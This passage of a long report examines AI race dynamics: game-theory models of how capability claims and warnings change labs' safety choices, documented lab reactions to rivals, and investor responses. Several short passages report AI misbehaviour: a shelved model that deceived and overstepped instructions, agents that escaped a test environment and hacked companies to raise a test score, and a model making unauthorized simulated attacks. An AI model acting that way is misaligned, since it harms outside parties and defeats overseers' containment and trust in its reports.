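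If each team knows only its own capability *x*, it chooses safety of *x*/(1 + *e*). If neither team knows even that, both choose *μ*/(2*e*). Neither figure can exceed 1. Averaged over all possible capabilities, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these chances of disaster for two teams:

| Maximum capability (*μ*) | Hostility (*e*) | Nobody knows | Each knows its own | Both know both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
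| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Ignorance is safest in every row because a team that doesn't know where it stands gains the least from cutting corners. But AI companies test their own models, so the last two columns are more realistic. Sharing information lowers the risk in the second row and raises it in the third.

Hostility determines how much a team will risk to avoid losing. Bova and colleagues added a promise that the winner will give part of its prize to good causes. If both teams value those causes as highly as winning the money themselves, promising half the prize has the same effect on safety as halving hostility, *e*. With a gap of 0.2 and an original *e* of 1, the leader's safety would double from 0.2 to 0.4.

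In this model the team with the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck. A country whose score is higher by *d* wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−*md*)), where *m* is how decisive a lead is and e is about 2.718. A lead of 0.2 wins 55% of the time when *m* is 1, 77% when *m* is 6 and 98% when *m* is 20.

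Their main result is that revealing capabilities has two opposing effects on the chance of disaster. Suppose luck plays no part in the race, and the leader has a capability of 1.4 and a hostility of 0.9. If the leader knows only its own capability, it chooses safety of 1.4/1.9, or 0.74, so the chance of disaster is 26%. If both sides then learn that the follower's capability is 0.5, the gap of 0.9 is wide enough for the leader to be completely safe. If they learn instead that the follower's capability is 1.3, the gap is only 0.1, so the leader cuts safety to 0.11 and the chance of disaster rises to 89%.

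When luck matters more, cutting safety gives less of an advantage, even in a close race, and public information is safer on average than private information. In the case that Emery-Xu and colleagues plotted, public information became more dangerous than private information once *m*, which rises as luck matters less, exceeded about 6. Nobody knows what *m* is for AI development, so the model cannot show whether revealing capabilities would make today's race safer.

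Emery-Xu and colleagues also describe an unverified claim that backfired. In October 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev said his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". The Soviet Union hoped to convince the United States that it was too far behind to compete, but the United States built up its own arsenal instead. By 1961 the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles and knew the Soviet Union had only four.

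Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that the United States might have held back if Khrushchev had proved his claim. But in the same month, the Soviet Union proved it could launch a satellite, and the United States sped up its satellite program too. They explain the difference by saying that the two countries were close in the space race but seemed far apart in missiles. A simpler explanation for both cases is that alarming news made the United States work faster.

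### Announcements that discourage a rival

A laboratory may announce progress hoping that its rivals will give up. Whether they do depends on what else they learn from the announcement. Suppose a prize is worth 100 and competing for it costs 30. A rival thinks there is a 50% chance that the technology is possible, and a 50% chance of winning if it is. Its expected winnings are 25, which is less than the cost of competing, so it stays out.

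A laboratory then proves that it has reached a milestone. Its rival learns that the technology is possible and that it has fallen behind. If the rival thinks its chance of winning has fallen to 40%, competing is worth 40 and it joins the race. If it thinks its chance has fallen to 20%, competing is worth only 20 and it stays out. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) cites a model of this kind by Shao and colleagues, in which firms reveal a milestone when the news would discourage rivals more than encourage them. Another model, by Kocourek and Kováč, shows when news of a breakthrough persuades a rival to stop its research.

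Discouraging rivals usually requires proof. If words alone could scare them off, a laboratory that was behind would use the same words, and its rivals would stop believing them. Khrushchev's claim had this weakness, because a country that was behind could also have made it.

Sharing research can slow the AI race in a way that announcing a model's capabilities does not. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) considers laboratories that publish every finding immediately. None can get ahead, so none gains by hurrying, and they slow to the pace they would have chosen together. In the paper's main scenario, this would lengthen a dangerous period of development from 18 months to 69. The 18 months is an assumption, and Gan notes that real laboratories publish late and keep some research private. When an executive boasts about a model, rivals hear that they are behind but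 get no help catching up, so the boast doesn't slow them down.

### A true warning that speeds up a rival

Ding's own model concerns warnings of danger. Laboratory A tests its AI model and sometimes finds proof of a dangerous ability, such as breaking into common software. It can publish a warning or stay silent. A warning helps defenders fix the problem, but it also suggests to a rival, Laboratory B, that A has made progress, because advanced laboratories find such dangers more often. B then decides whether to speed up, a response Ding calls pursuit.

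In Ding's numerical example, laboratory A finds a danger 20% of the time. It has a 70% chance of being advanced if it has found one and a 10% chance if it has not. Before any news, B therefore puts the chance that A is advanced at 22%.

B gains 10 from speeding up if A is advanced, because B then has a contested market to win back, and gains nothing otherwise. B also loses 3 by speeding up, or 6 if the danger is real, because an accident would hurt B too. After a warning, B is therefore better off speeding up only if it is more than 60% sure that A is advanced.

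A's gain from warning, *b*, includes a lower risk of accidents and any outside reward. Preparing the warning reduces A's payoff by *k*, which is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 12. If B speeds up, A loses 3 if A is advanced and 1 if it is not. Let *x* be the probability that B speeds up after a warning. A warns if *k* is below *b* − 3*x* when it is advanced, or below *b* − *x* when it is less advanced.

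In the next case, *b* is 4. If B never sped up, both types would warn equally often. Advanced laboratories would then issue 70% of the warnings, so B would want to speed up. If B always sped up, advanced laboratories would warn only when *k* was below 1, and the others would warn whenever *k* was below 3. Advanced laboratories would then issue only 44% of the warnings, so B would no longer want to speed up.

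The two sides are in equilibrium when B speeds up after 60.61% of warnings. Advanced laboratories then issue exactly 60% of the warnings, so B gains nothing by changing how often it speeds up. B does not have to choose at random, since Ding gets a similar pattern if rivals have different costs of speeding up.

A warning reduces the chance of an accident by 3 percentage points, and pursuit raises it by 4. When *b* is 4, each warning therefore reduces the risk by about 0.58 points on average. But A issues a warning in only 4.24% of all cases, so the overall risk falls by 0.0244 points from an initial 3.6%.

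If an outside reward raises *b* to 7, more laboratories issue warnings, but B speeds up after every one. Each warning adds a percentage point of risk, and the overall risk rises by 0.0767 points. The middle column of the table shows the results when *b* is 4 and A can also report confidentially to defenders.

| | *b* = 4 | *b* = 4, with a confidential channel | *b* = 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced laboratories that report a danger they have found | 18.18% | 31.25% | 33.33% |
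| Other laboratories that report a danger they have found | 28.28% | 32.64% | 50.00% |
| Public warnings that come from advanced laboratories | 60.00% | 60.00% | 60.87% |
| Pursuit after a public warning | 60.61% | 8.33% | 100% |
| Change in accident risk (percentage points) | −0.0244 | −0.1593 | +0.0767 |

The confidential channel reaches fewer defenders, so using it gives A 3.75 instead of 4. An advanced laboratory will give up that 0.25 to avoid a loss of 3 if the chance of pursuit is above 0.25/3, or 8.33%. If B pursued more often than that, every advanced laboratory would report confidentially, and B would have no reason to react to public warnings. Pursuit therefore settles at 8.33%. The reduction in accident risk is more than six times as large as before, assuming confidential reports never leak to B.

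The rate of pursuit varies widely across the table, but the share of public warnings that come from advanced laboratories barely changes. Someone who studied only those warnings could easily miss the effect on the race.

Ding also proves that voluntary warnings reduce the overall risk if a laboratory's only reason to warn is to reduce its own risk from an accident, because it would not otherwise accept the disadvantages of warning. The proof does not apply if the laboratory is also rewarded for warning, and Ding counts publicity as a reward. In the example, risk falls most when a modest reward raises *b* to 2.475, and warnings do more harm than good once *b* exceeds 4.95. If Anthropic's warning about Mythos also helped to sell its products, the proof would not apply to it.

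The results depend on two assumptions. The first is that B can still catch up with an advanced rival, since news of an unbeatable lead would discourage B. The second is that pursuit hurts advanced laboratories more than less advanced ones, which is why the advanced ones stay silent more often.

### What changes if the warning may be false

Ding assumes that every warning is true and that everyone can check it, so a laboratory without evidence cannot issue one. Claims by AI executives are often neither true nor checkable by everyone, and we can use Ding's numbers to see how much this matters.

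Suppose any laboratory could issue the same warning without spending or risking anything, and all of them did. The warning would become cheap talk, and nobody would react to it. B would learn nothing and would still put the chance that A was advanced at 22%. It would lose 1.4 on average by speeding up, so it would keep to its schedule. Defenders would have no specific flaw to fix.

Suppose that only some of the warnings are false, and ignore the tendency of advanced laboratories to stay silent. B gains 1 on average by speeding up after a true warning, because there is a 70% chance that A is advanced. It loses 2 on average by speeding up after a false one, because that chance is only 10%. B therefore gains from reacting to a source that is sometimes wrong, as long as fewer than one-third of its warnings are false.

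If B does react to a false warning, the public faces more risk and gets no benefit. In Ding's example, pursuit still adds one percentage point to the accident risk, and defenders gain nothing to offset it.

A plain boast may provoke a rival more easily than a warning does. A true warning tells B that speeding up is dangerous, so B reacts only if it is at least 60% sure that A is advanced. If B heard about A's progress and thought there was no danger, it would react at 30%.

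### Slow monitoring and mistrust

Companies may also want to know whether a rival has stopped. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two firms, each improving a dangerous technology until it decides to stop for good. While either continues, a disaster could end the profits of both. Each would rather stop if the other does, but when one stops, the other finds out only after a random delay.

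In the numerical example, the chance of disaster is about 63% in each period of racing. Suppose first that each firm knows its rival is rational. If news takes more than 15 periods to arrive on average, both firms may race forever, because a firm that stopped would wait too long for its rival to follow. If news arrives faster, both eventually stop.

Mistrust makes this much harder. Suppose each firm thinks there is an 8.3% chance that its rival is rational and a 91.7% chance that its rival will never stop. The firm can stop at the same moment a rational rival would, wait for proof that the rival has stopped, stop first and hope the rival follows, or race forever. The table uses Fudenberg and Koh's formulas to give the value of each choice as a multiple of the firm's current profit per period.

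| Average delay (periods) | Stop together | Wait for proof | Stop first | Race forever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.51 | 1.42 | 0.86 | 1.18 |
| 1 | 1.51 | 1.65 | 1.07 | 1.18 |
| 0.5 | 1.51 | 1.75 | 1.20 | 1.18 |

With a delay of four periods, stopping together is better than waiting for proof, so two rational firms can both stop at once. They may also both race forever, because neither wants to stop alone. More transparency makes the outcome worse if it cuts the delay to one period. Waiting becomes more attractive because the proof arrives sooner, so each firm waits for the other, neither stops, and disaster is certain.

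With a delay of half a period, stopping first is slightly better than racing forever, because a rational rival will soon see that the firm has stopped and follow. Two rational firms are then no longer certain to race forever, but the formulas guarantee only that the chance is at most about 90%. Even if each firm could see instantly that the other had stopped, that limit would fall only to about 30%.

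In this model, faster news does harm only because firms are not certain that their rivals are rational. If they were certain, it would only help. The results also assume that a firm that stops can never restart, and a real company could not easily prove that it had stopped for good. A chief executive's promise to pause would not replace the monitoring in the model, because a firm that intended to keep racing could make the same promise.

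### The delay before deployment

Companies can hide progress as well as pauses. Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* shows that a firm can build a lead by racing secretly during the delay *L* before it deploys its new technology. Whether this is worth doing depends on how much the firm earns before its rival notices and starts racing too.

Suppose safety advances at half the firms' maximum speed. Improving its own technology by one unit raises the logarithm of a firm's profit by 2, and an equal improvement by its rival lowers it by 1. The firm discounts future profits at a rate of 3 per unit of time, and disaster strikes at a constant rate of 0.9 whenever technology is ahead of safety. If both firms keep pace with safety forever, each earns 0.400 in total, measured against its initial profit. A firm that secretly races instead earns

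0.417 − 0.072 × e^(−2.4*L*).

Restraint earns 0.400. If rivals discover secret racing without delay, it earns 0.345, so neither firm wants to start. Racing earns 0.382 with a delay of 0.3 units of time and 0.410 with a delay of 1. The two strategies are equally profitable at a delay of about 0.61, so restraint can last only if rivals discover each other's progress within that time. Under these assumptions, either firm could make restraint easier by committing to reveal its internal progress before deployment, and Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an evaluator working inside the company could do this.

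Revealing progress helps here partly because both firms know they start level. Disclosure can show a firm that its rival has abandoned restraint, but it cannot show that the race is closer than the firm thought. Real laboratories do not know exactly how far apart they are. A report proving that one laboratory had not secretly pulled ahead might also show a competitor that it was close enough to win, which Emery-Xu and colleagues found to be the most dangerous thing for a competitor to learn.

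## Have rival laboratories changed their plans because of claims?

At least one has. In September 2026 OpenAI spent millions of dollars on unsolved mathematical problems after hearing a rumor about a rival's success, and has said so publicly. The better-known cases, such as Google's hurried answer to ChatGPT, were mainly reactions to products that people could already use.

### How to tell whether a claim caused a change

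A release soon after a rival's announcement is weak evidence that the announcement prompted it, because leading laboratories release models so often. A company that released a model every 30 days and ignored its rivals would have a 47% chance of releasing one in the 14 days after any given announcement.

A convincing case that a claim changed a competitor's plans must show that the competitor had a plan before it heard the claim and changed it on a known date afterward. The competitor's own account or internal documents must also give the claim as the reason.

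To show that a claim changed a rival's plans, the effect of the claim must also be separable from that of a product. When a company releases a model and wins customers with it, nobody can tell whether an announcement alone would have had the same effect. A rival's admission that it reacted is more convincing than a denial, because admitting it makes the rival look as if it is behind.

### The Navier–Stokes rumor

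In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for solving each of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. One concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. The problem is whether a flow that starts out smooth can break down, with the fluid's speed growing without limit in a finite time.

OpenAI had been training a new internal model since 28 August 2026, which was doing unusually well at mathematics. On 1 September, the company's researchers heard rumors that someone had solved two of the Millennium problems. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the rumors and the model's performance inspired the company to attempt every Millennium problem that was still open.

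OpenAI divided its AI agents into groups whose members could message each other. It asked some groups to prove that Navier–Stokes flows always stay smooth and others to prove the opposite. It also gave agents easier problems, including one about the Euler equations, which leave out a fluid's internal friction (viscosity). Nearly 100 agents solved the Euler problem in about 50 hours.

Because of the Euler result, OpenAI decided that Navier–Stokes was the most promising target. The company reassigned agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes, showed them the Euler solution and upgraded them to a newer version of the model. Staff also used Codex to collect the best ideas from each group and pass them to the others. On 5 September, about 88 hours after the first agents started, a group of roughly 10,000 agents proved that a flow can break down. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours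 to translate the proof into Lean and verify it.

OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy*. The agents produced about 300 billion tokens across all the problems. Willison's blog post *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) calculates that this would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public price. At that price, the 130 billion tokens used for Navier–Stokes would cost $6.5 million. OpenAI has not published the internal model's running costs.

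Sam Altman confirmed on X that OpenAI had made the attempt because of online rumors about a success by Anthropic's models, adding that "we were curious if ours could do it too", according to TNW's *OpenAI’s Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit*.

### What the rumor got wrong

The rumor concerned two mathematicians, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. They had not solved even one Millennium problem, let alone two. Their main result was that the Euler equations can break down when a smooth outside force pushes the fluid. They also said they had an unverified proof for a somewhat easier version of Navier–Stokes, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*.

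The work was also less closely tied to Anthropic than the rumor suggested. Buckmaster describes it as a personal collaboration, and the pair used OpenAI's models as well as Anthropic's. Sébastien Bubeck, an OpenAI researcher, says Alpöge's posts on X led the company to believe it was at least partly an Anthropic project. No Anthropic executive had announced anything, so OpenAI was reacting to a rumor.

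OpenAI says it learned what the pair had proved only after 6 September, by which time it had already spent the money, finished its own proof and contacted them to offer a joint announcement. Buckmaster says he had told a mathematician at OpenAI three days earlier that people were confused about which problem had been solved, though he did not say which one it was.

A false claim can therefore start a real research effort, and a correction may come too late to stop it. This rumor, however, exaggerated a real advance on a closely related problem, and Navier–Stokes turned out to be within reach. Willison compares the episode to computer security, where a rumor of a bug can now be enough for someone to find it by setting agents to search. A baseless rumor might have prompted the same spending, since OpenAI could not tell on 1 September whether this one had any basis.

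The case is strong on two parts of the test, because the change has a date and OpenAI has given the cause. Buckmaster agrees about the order of events. He says OpenAI eventually told him that it had sent its first prompt after news of the pair's work reached it. But the case lacks an earlier plan. OpenAI would probably have tried its new model on hard mathematics anyway, so the rumor may have changed only when it did so and how much it spent.

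OpenAI's explanation was also convenient. Buckmaster had questioned whether the company knew more than a rumor, because the pair had put their drafts into Codex throughout the project. If OpenAI had known their method, the claim alone would explain less of what it did. Bubeck denied using the pair's prompts or proofs, although OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof used a similar method, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*. OpenAI says that nobody looked at the pair's data, but that it cannot rule out that anonymized data from their use of its products helped improve its models. No independent party has settled the dispute.

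The news also changed the pair's own plans. By their own account, they had intended to spend longer making their AI-generated proofs readable. When they learned that word of their progress had reached OpenAI, they published late on 7 September, about 12 hours before OpenAI did. Buckmaster apologized for one of the papers, which he said "can only be described as AI slop". The rush made the paper harder to read but did not make the Euler result less reliable, because Lean had already verified the proof.

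Rivalry also hindered cooperation. Bubeck says he wanted to let the pair use OpenAI's internal model so they could get from Euler to Navier–Stokes themselves, but did not know how to handle giving an Anthropic employee access. Buckmaster says Bubeck wanted Alpöge removed as an author, but Bubeck denies ever asking for this on Alpöge's own work.

### Google after ChatGPT

Google declared a "code red" after OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, later said that "in a different world" Google would probably have launched its chatbot "maybe a few months down the line" (Goldman, 2025, *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges*). He added that the chatbot had not yet reached a standard people would have accepted from Google.

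Pichai's account is good evidence that Google reacted, since he had little reason to invent it. It is weaker evidence about how the release date of Google's chatbot, Bard, was affected, because he did not say exactly when Bard would otherwise have appeared. Bard reached the public in March 2023, almost four months after ChatGPT. In any case, Google was responding to a product that anyone could try rather than to an unverified claim.

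### OpenAI after DeepSeek R1

In late January 2025 Altman praised R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and wrote that "we will pull up some releases", meaning OpenAI would bring them forward. He did not say which. BGR's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Responds To DeepSeek Hype* guessed he might mean o3, which OpenAI had already unveiled. Without the original release dates, nobody can check whether OpenAI released anything earlier than planned.

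Days later Altman said that OpenAI was "on the wrong side of history" and needed a new approach to open-source AI, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is ‘on the wrong side of history’* (2025). He made both remarks after R1 had already impressed OpenAI's customers and investors. He singled out what R1 could do for its price, which any user could judge.

### OpenAI's "code red"

OpenAI's behavior in late 2025 allows a rough comparison of how it responded to reports about a rival's model and to the model itself. Altman first sent staff a memo warning that Google's progress might cause "temporary economic headwinds". According to The Decoder, the memo followed reports that Google had developed a model that seemed to have leapfrogged OpenAI. The Rundown dates the memo to October, before Google released that model, Gemini 3, in mid-November. Goldman dates the memo to late November,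 but October is more likely because news sites were already describing the memo by November 21.

In that memo Altman mostly told staff to keep going. "We need to stay focused through short-term competitive pressure," he wrote, and he was willing to let OpenAI fall behind temporarily while it pursued more ambitious research. He also mentioned a new model, codenamed Shallotpeat, meant to fix problems in OpenAI's training. The public accounts do not show whether OpenAI started developing it because of Google.

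In his second memo, on 1 December, Altman declared a "code red" and moved staff to ChatGPT. By then Gemini 3 was on sale and led many benchmarks. Google's chatbot had grown from 450 million monthly users in July to 650 million in October. OpenAI delayed its plans for advertising and for shopping and health agents, according to The Decoder's *Altman memo*. Slowing traffic to ChatGPT was another reason for these changes, according to IBTimes UK's *Sam Altman's OpenAI Rushes GPT-5.2 to Market After 'Code Red'*.

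The internal memo, the delayed projects and the date make this one of the best-documented reactions by any AI company. But OpenAI was reacting to a product and the threat of losing customers, rather than to a claim. When it had only reports, it apparently changed its plans much less.

It is less certain that Google's success changed the release date of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI launched on 11 December. BGR's *ChatGPT's Big GPT-5.2 Upgrade Expected This Week* cites a report in The Verge that OpenAI had planned to release the model later that month but moved it forward because of competitors. Fidji Simo, who runs OpenAI's applications business, said the code red had helped but was "not the reason it is coming out this week in particular". According to *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind* (Kahn, 2025), she said the company had worked on the model for many months, and some customers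 had been testing it for several weeks. Both accounts could be true, because OpenAI could have built the model before Gemini 3 appeared and then moved the launch forward.

### OpenAI after Claude Mythos

Anthropic's announcement of Claude Mythos in April 2026 is a better test of a claim's effect, because most people could not use the model. OpenAI offered its own restricted cybersecurity models soon afterward, apparently in response.

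OpenAI had been giving vetted security professionals special access through a program since February, and it was already finalizing a model similar to Mythos when Anthropic made its announcement. This suggests that the announcement did not prompt OpenAI's plans. Anthropic's publicity may have affected the timing or presentation of OpenAI's release, but the sequence of events does not show that it did.

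The table applies the same test to each case.

| Case | Trigger | Earlier plan | Change | Company's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes, 2026 | Rumor | Unknown | Effort began after 1 September | OpenAI credits the rumor and its new model |
| Bard, 2023 | Product | Launch at an uncertain later date | Launched in March | Pichai says Google would have waited |
| DeepSeek R1, 2025 | Product | Unknown | Unnamed releases brought forward | Altman announced it |
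| Code red, 2025 | Product and fear of losing users | Advertising and agents | Delayed on 1 December | Altman's memo cites competition |
| GPT-5.2, 2025 | Product | Reportedly later in December | Launched on 11 December | OpenAI denies a direct response |
| Cybersecurity models, 2026 | Claim | Program began in February | None established | None that credits Mythos |

Public evidence probably understates how often claims change rival laboratories' plans. A laboratory that shortened a project after hearing a rival's claim would rarely announce it, and the Navier–Stokes case became public only because of a dispute over credit.

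### Did laboratories cut safety testing?

The best evidence that competition weakened a safety review comes from Google. *Google's rush to win in AI led to ethical lapses, employees say* (The Star, 2023) reports that one employee who tested Bard before its launch called it "a pathological liar". In February 2023 another wrote, "Bard is worse than useless: please do not launch." The following month Jen Gennai, who led AI governance at Google, overruled a risk evaluation that had found Bard could cause harm and was not ready, according to Digital Trends. Both articles draw on the same Bloomberg investigation, so they count as one source.

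Google also created a fast-track review called the "Green Lane" and planned to "recalibrate" how much risk it would accept when releasing AI. These decisions suggest that Google lowered its standards after ChatGPT's release, but they do not show how much testing it skipped.

The evidence about GPT-5.2 is thinner. Some employees reportedly asked OpenAI to delay the model so they could improve it, according to *OpenAI fires back at Google with GPT-5.2 after ‘code red’ memo*. They may have wanted better answers rather than more safety testing. Simo denied that OpenAI had rushed the release and said the model was safer than its predecessors, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates ChatGPT after "Code Red" scramble* (2025).

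Neither company was responding to a claim alone. OpenAI did respond to a claim alone in the Navier–Stokes case, but it ran an internal test rather than releasing a model, and it says it kept its usual monitoring and isolation in place. None of these cases therefore shows that a company shortened its safety tests because of an unverified claim. The models of pursuit in which a claim raises the risk of an accident remain plausible, but these cases do not confirm that claims have this effect.

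### When OpenAI slowed down

Competition does not decide every release. OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 and expected it to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026). On 28 September, the company confirmed that it would not release the model because it "didn’t quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

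The model had done badly on alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was more prone to deception than earlier models and more likely to go beyond its instructions when pursuing a task. Jackson (2026) notes in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* that the news came a day before OpenAI's developer conference and that some users promised to switch to Anthropic.

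The case has an earlier plan and a dated change, which the company attributed to safety. Some people will suspect that OpenAI wanted to make its technology sound powerful. Jackson replies that investors had been reacting badly to safety concerns, so the announcement was a risky way to attract them.

But OpenAI was in a good position to wait. It had launched GPT-6 Astra less than four weeks earlier, it kept the shelved model's base for later versions, and it released GPT-6.2 Astra by November. Its standard was also not obviously strict. On the day the news broke, the UK AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra, which was already on sale, had carried out unauthorized attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. The decision shows that a leading company will sometimes accept a delay, but it doesn't show that the company would do so if it were far behind.

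OpenAI had also stopped work earlier in the year, because of an accident rather than warnings. On 21 July it disclosed that its agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked at least two companies, including the AI platform Hugging Face, to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test. Altman said the breach forced OpenAI to pause model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Axios later reported that the pause covered parts of OpenAI's frontier development.

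### Can claims of progress build support for restraint?

In late July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a petition asking the US government to back an international system for slowing AI development. They wrote that no laboratory could slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure". Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording.

Axios traces this pressure to a series of disclosures. Anthropic announced Mythos in April. In June it said Claude was writing more than 80% of its internal code, and called for a way to coordinate a global pause. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach a week before the petition. The order of events is consistent with the idea that news of rapid progress builds support for restraint, but it doesn't show how much the two capability claims contributed and how much the breach did. Altman's account suggests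 the breach mattered more, since he called it the first he had felt "viscerally".

Claims and calls for restraint came even closer together in September. On 5 September, OpenAI's agents finished the Navier–Stokes proof, which a rumor about a rival had helped prompt. The next day, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that "racing forward at all costs seems absurd" to anyone who grasps the stakes, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. When OpenAI announced the proof, it said its goals might require "more deliberate choices about the pace of progress".

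OpenAI's actions did not directly contradict Pachocki, because a company can test a model on mathematics without racing at all costs. But a call for everyone to slow down is weak evidence of restraint unless the speaker gives something up. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, pointed out that OpenAI had tried to weaken or defeat state proposals for mandatory outside audits. Shelving a model is better evidence than signing a petition, because the company may lose customers.

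The same news can also persuade people to go faster. That week the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." He and the petition's signatories agreed that AI was advancing quickly and that slowing down alone was dangerous. They disagreed about whether rivals could be persuaded to stop, which can't be determined from a claim about what a model can do.

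## How do capability claims move investors and public opinion?

A capability claim can cut a company's market value by billions of dollars in a day, and often the company that loses value did not make the claim. Economists have tried to measure these effects, but other news usually makes the results less clear. There is much less evidence on whether executives' claims change what the public believes.

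### How a claim reaches a share price

A share is worth roughly the profits that investors expect the company to earn per share, with distant profits counting for less. If investors expect a company to earn $10 a share every year and want a 10% annual return, they will pay about $100 for a share. Suppose another company then announces an AI product, and investors decide there is a 20% chance that it will halve those profits. The expected profit falls to $9 and the share price falls 10%, to $90, even though investors think the product probably won't hurt the company.

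A capability claim may raise the profits that investors expect from the company that makes it. It may also change what they expect from suppliers, such as the chipmaker Nvidia, and from firms whose products AI might replace.

The effects of capability claims are easier to see on suppliers and threatened firms than on OpenAI and Anthropic, which grew through private funding. Private investors have to judge the same claims, but a private company's valuation usually changes only when it raises money, so nobody can look up how it moved on the day of an announcement.

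### Measuring the effect of one announcement

On 23 February 2026 Anthropic said in a blog post that its Claude Code tool could help teams modernize COBOL programs "in quarters instead of years". COBOL is an old programming language, and many banks, insurers and governments run COBOL programs on IBM computers. IBM's shares fell 13.2% that day, their largest daily drop since October 2000 (Thomas, 2026, *IBM posts steepest daily drop since 2000*).

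Economists use an event study to estimate how much of a fall like this was unusual. They predict the share's return from that of the whole market and subtract the prediction from what happened:

abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return)

Here α is the share's usual return when the market is flat, and β is how strongly the share tends to move with the market. Researchers estimate both from earlier trading data, often several months' worth.

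The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, fell 1% on the day of IBM's drop, according to *Stocks drop after Trump ramps up new tariffs* (Choe, 2026). Suppose, using invented figures, that IBM's α is zero and its β is 0.7. Its predicted return is then −0.7%, so its abnormal return is −12.5%. If IBM's unexplained daily moves are typically about 1.5%, this one was about eight times as large, and chance is a very poor explanation for it.

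Even so, the blog post may not have caused the whole fall. President Trump had raised tariffs over the weekend, and comparing IBM with the market only partly adjusts for that. The Edge Singapore also linked falls in technology, delivery and payment shares to a Citrini Research report on how AI might harm various industries. A fund of software companies lost 4.8%. If we compare IBM with that fund instead of the whole market, and assume that the two normally move together, IBM's abnormal return shrinks from −12.5% to −8.4%.

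The smaller figure may understate the effect, because Anthropic's announcements were probably also pushing down other software shares. Brattle's *How Spillover Effects Can Skew AI Securities Class Actions* (2026) describes the opposite error. If bad news for the chipmaker Intel lifts its rival AMD, an index that includes AMD will rise too. The method then predicts too high a return for Intel and overstates Intel's fall.

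### Software and security shares in early 2026

IBM's fall was one of several that followed Anthropic announcements. The first came after Anthropic announced a plug-in for legal work. The S&P 500's software and services index lost nearly 4% in one day, and the sector lost about $830 billion in six trading days, according to *AI-Driven Code Analysis*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank.

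On Friday 20 February, Anthropic released Claude Code Security, which scans programs for flaws and suggests repairs. It was a limited preview, so few investors could have tried it. JFrog, which helps companies manage the software they build, lost nearly a quarter of its value that day. CrowdStrike, a much larger security company, fell 9.8% the following Monday.

CSIS argues that investors overreacted. Anthropic's tool examines code before anyone runs it, while CrowdStrike's products detect attacks on systems already in use. So even if Anthropic had described its tool accurately, the tool would not have replaced what CrowdStrike sells. Security shares recovered somewhat over the next few days, which fits this view, though other news could have lifted them. Investors may have been reacting to what Anthropic might build next rather than to the tool itself.

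Anthropic's COBOL post claimed less than the reaction to it suggested. Anthropic wrote that Claude Code could automate exploring and analyzing old programs, which it said takes most of the effort. IBM already sold AI tools for the same job (Fortune, 2026). Investors also could not quickly check the claim about speed, because the first results were months away. Anthropic itself said a project would still take quarters.

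*AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026) applied an event study to 31 companies around three dates in early 2026. Eight, including IBM, sell services for old computer systems, and 16 are financial companies that may depend on such systems. The other seven are software and infrastructure companies whose average return served as the benchmark. The table shows average abnormal returns from the trading day before each date to the day after.

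| Date | News | Service companies | Financial companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 January | Anthropic's plans for delivering services | −2.2% | −1.0% |
| 24 February | Reaction to the COBOL post | −6.4% | −2.6% |
| 5 March | Anthropic's report on AI and jobs | 0.0% | −3.1% |

The service companies' fall in February is about four and a half times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. But shares in banks and insurers also fell, even though cheaper modernization should help them. American Express, one of the 16 financial companies, dropped more than 6.5% on the day of the Citrini report. Companies that mentioned old systems more often in their official filings did not reliably fall further than the others. Investors evidently marked down a type of business, but the study cannot show how much of that was due to what Anthropic had claimed.

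### DeepSeek's cost claim

The largest fall in share prices followed a claim about cost. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model on 20 January 2025, and American investors hardly reacted for several days. On 27 January Nvidia's shares fell 17%, erasing roughly $600 billion of its value (McKenna, 2025, *Nvidia sheds $600 billion in market cap*). In Europe, shares in three chip-equipment makers fell between 7% and 12%.

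Anyone could download R1 and test it, so its abilities were not in much doubt. Investors were worried about how little DeepSeek seemed to have spent. An analyst quoted in Morningstar's *Tech Stocks Slide on Chinese AI Disruption* said the case for buying shares in AI suppliers had been that more spending produced better models. If a company could build a leading model cheaply, the big laboratories might buy fewer chips.

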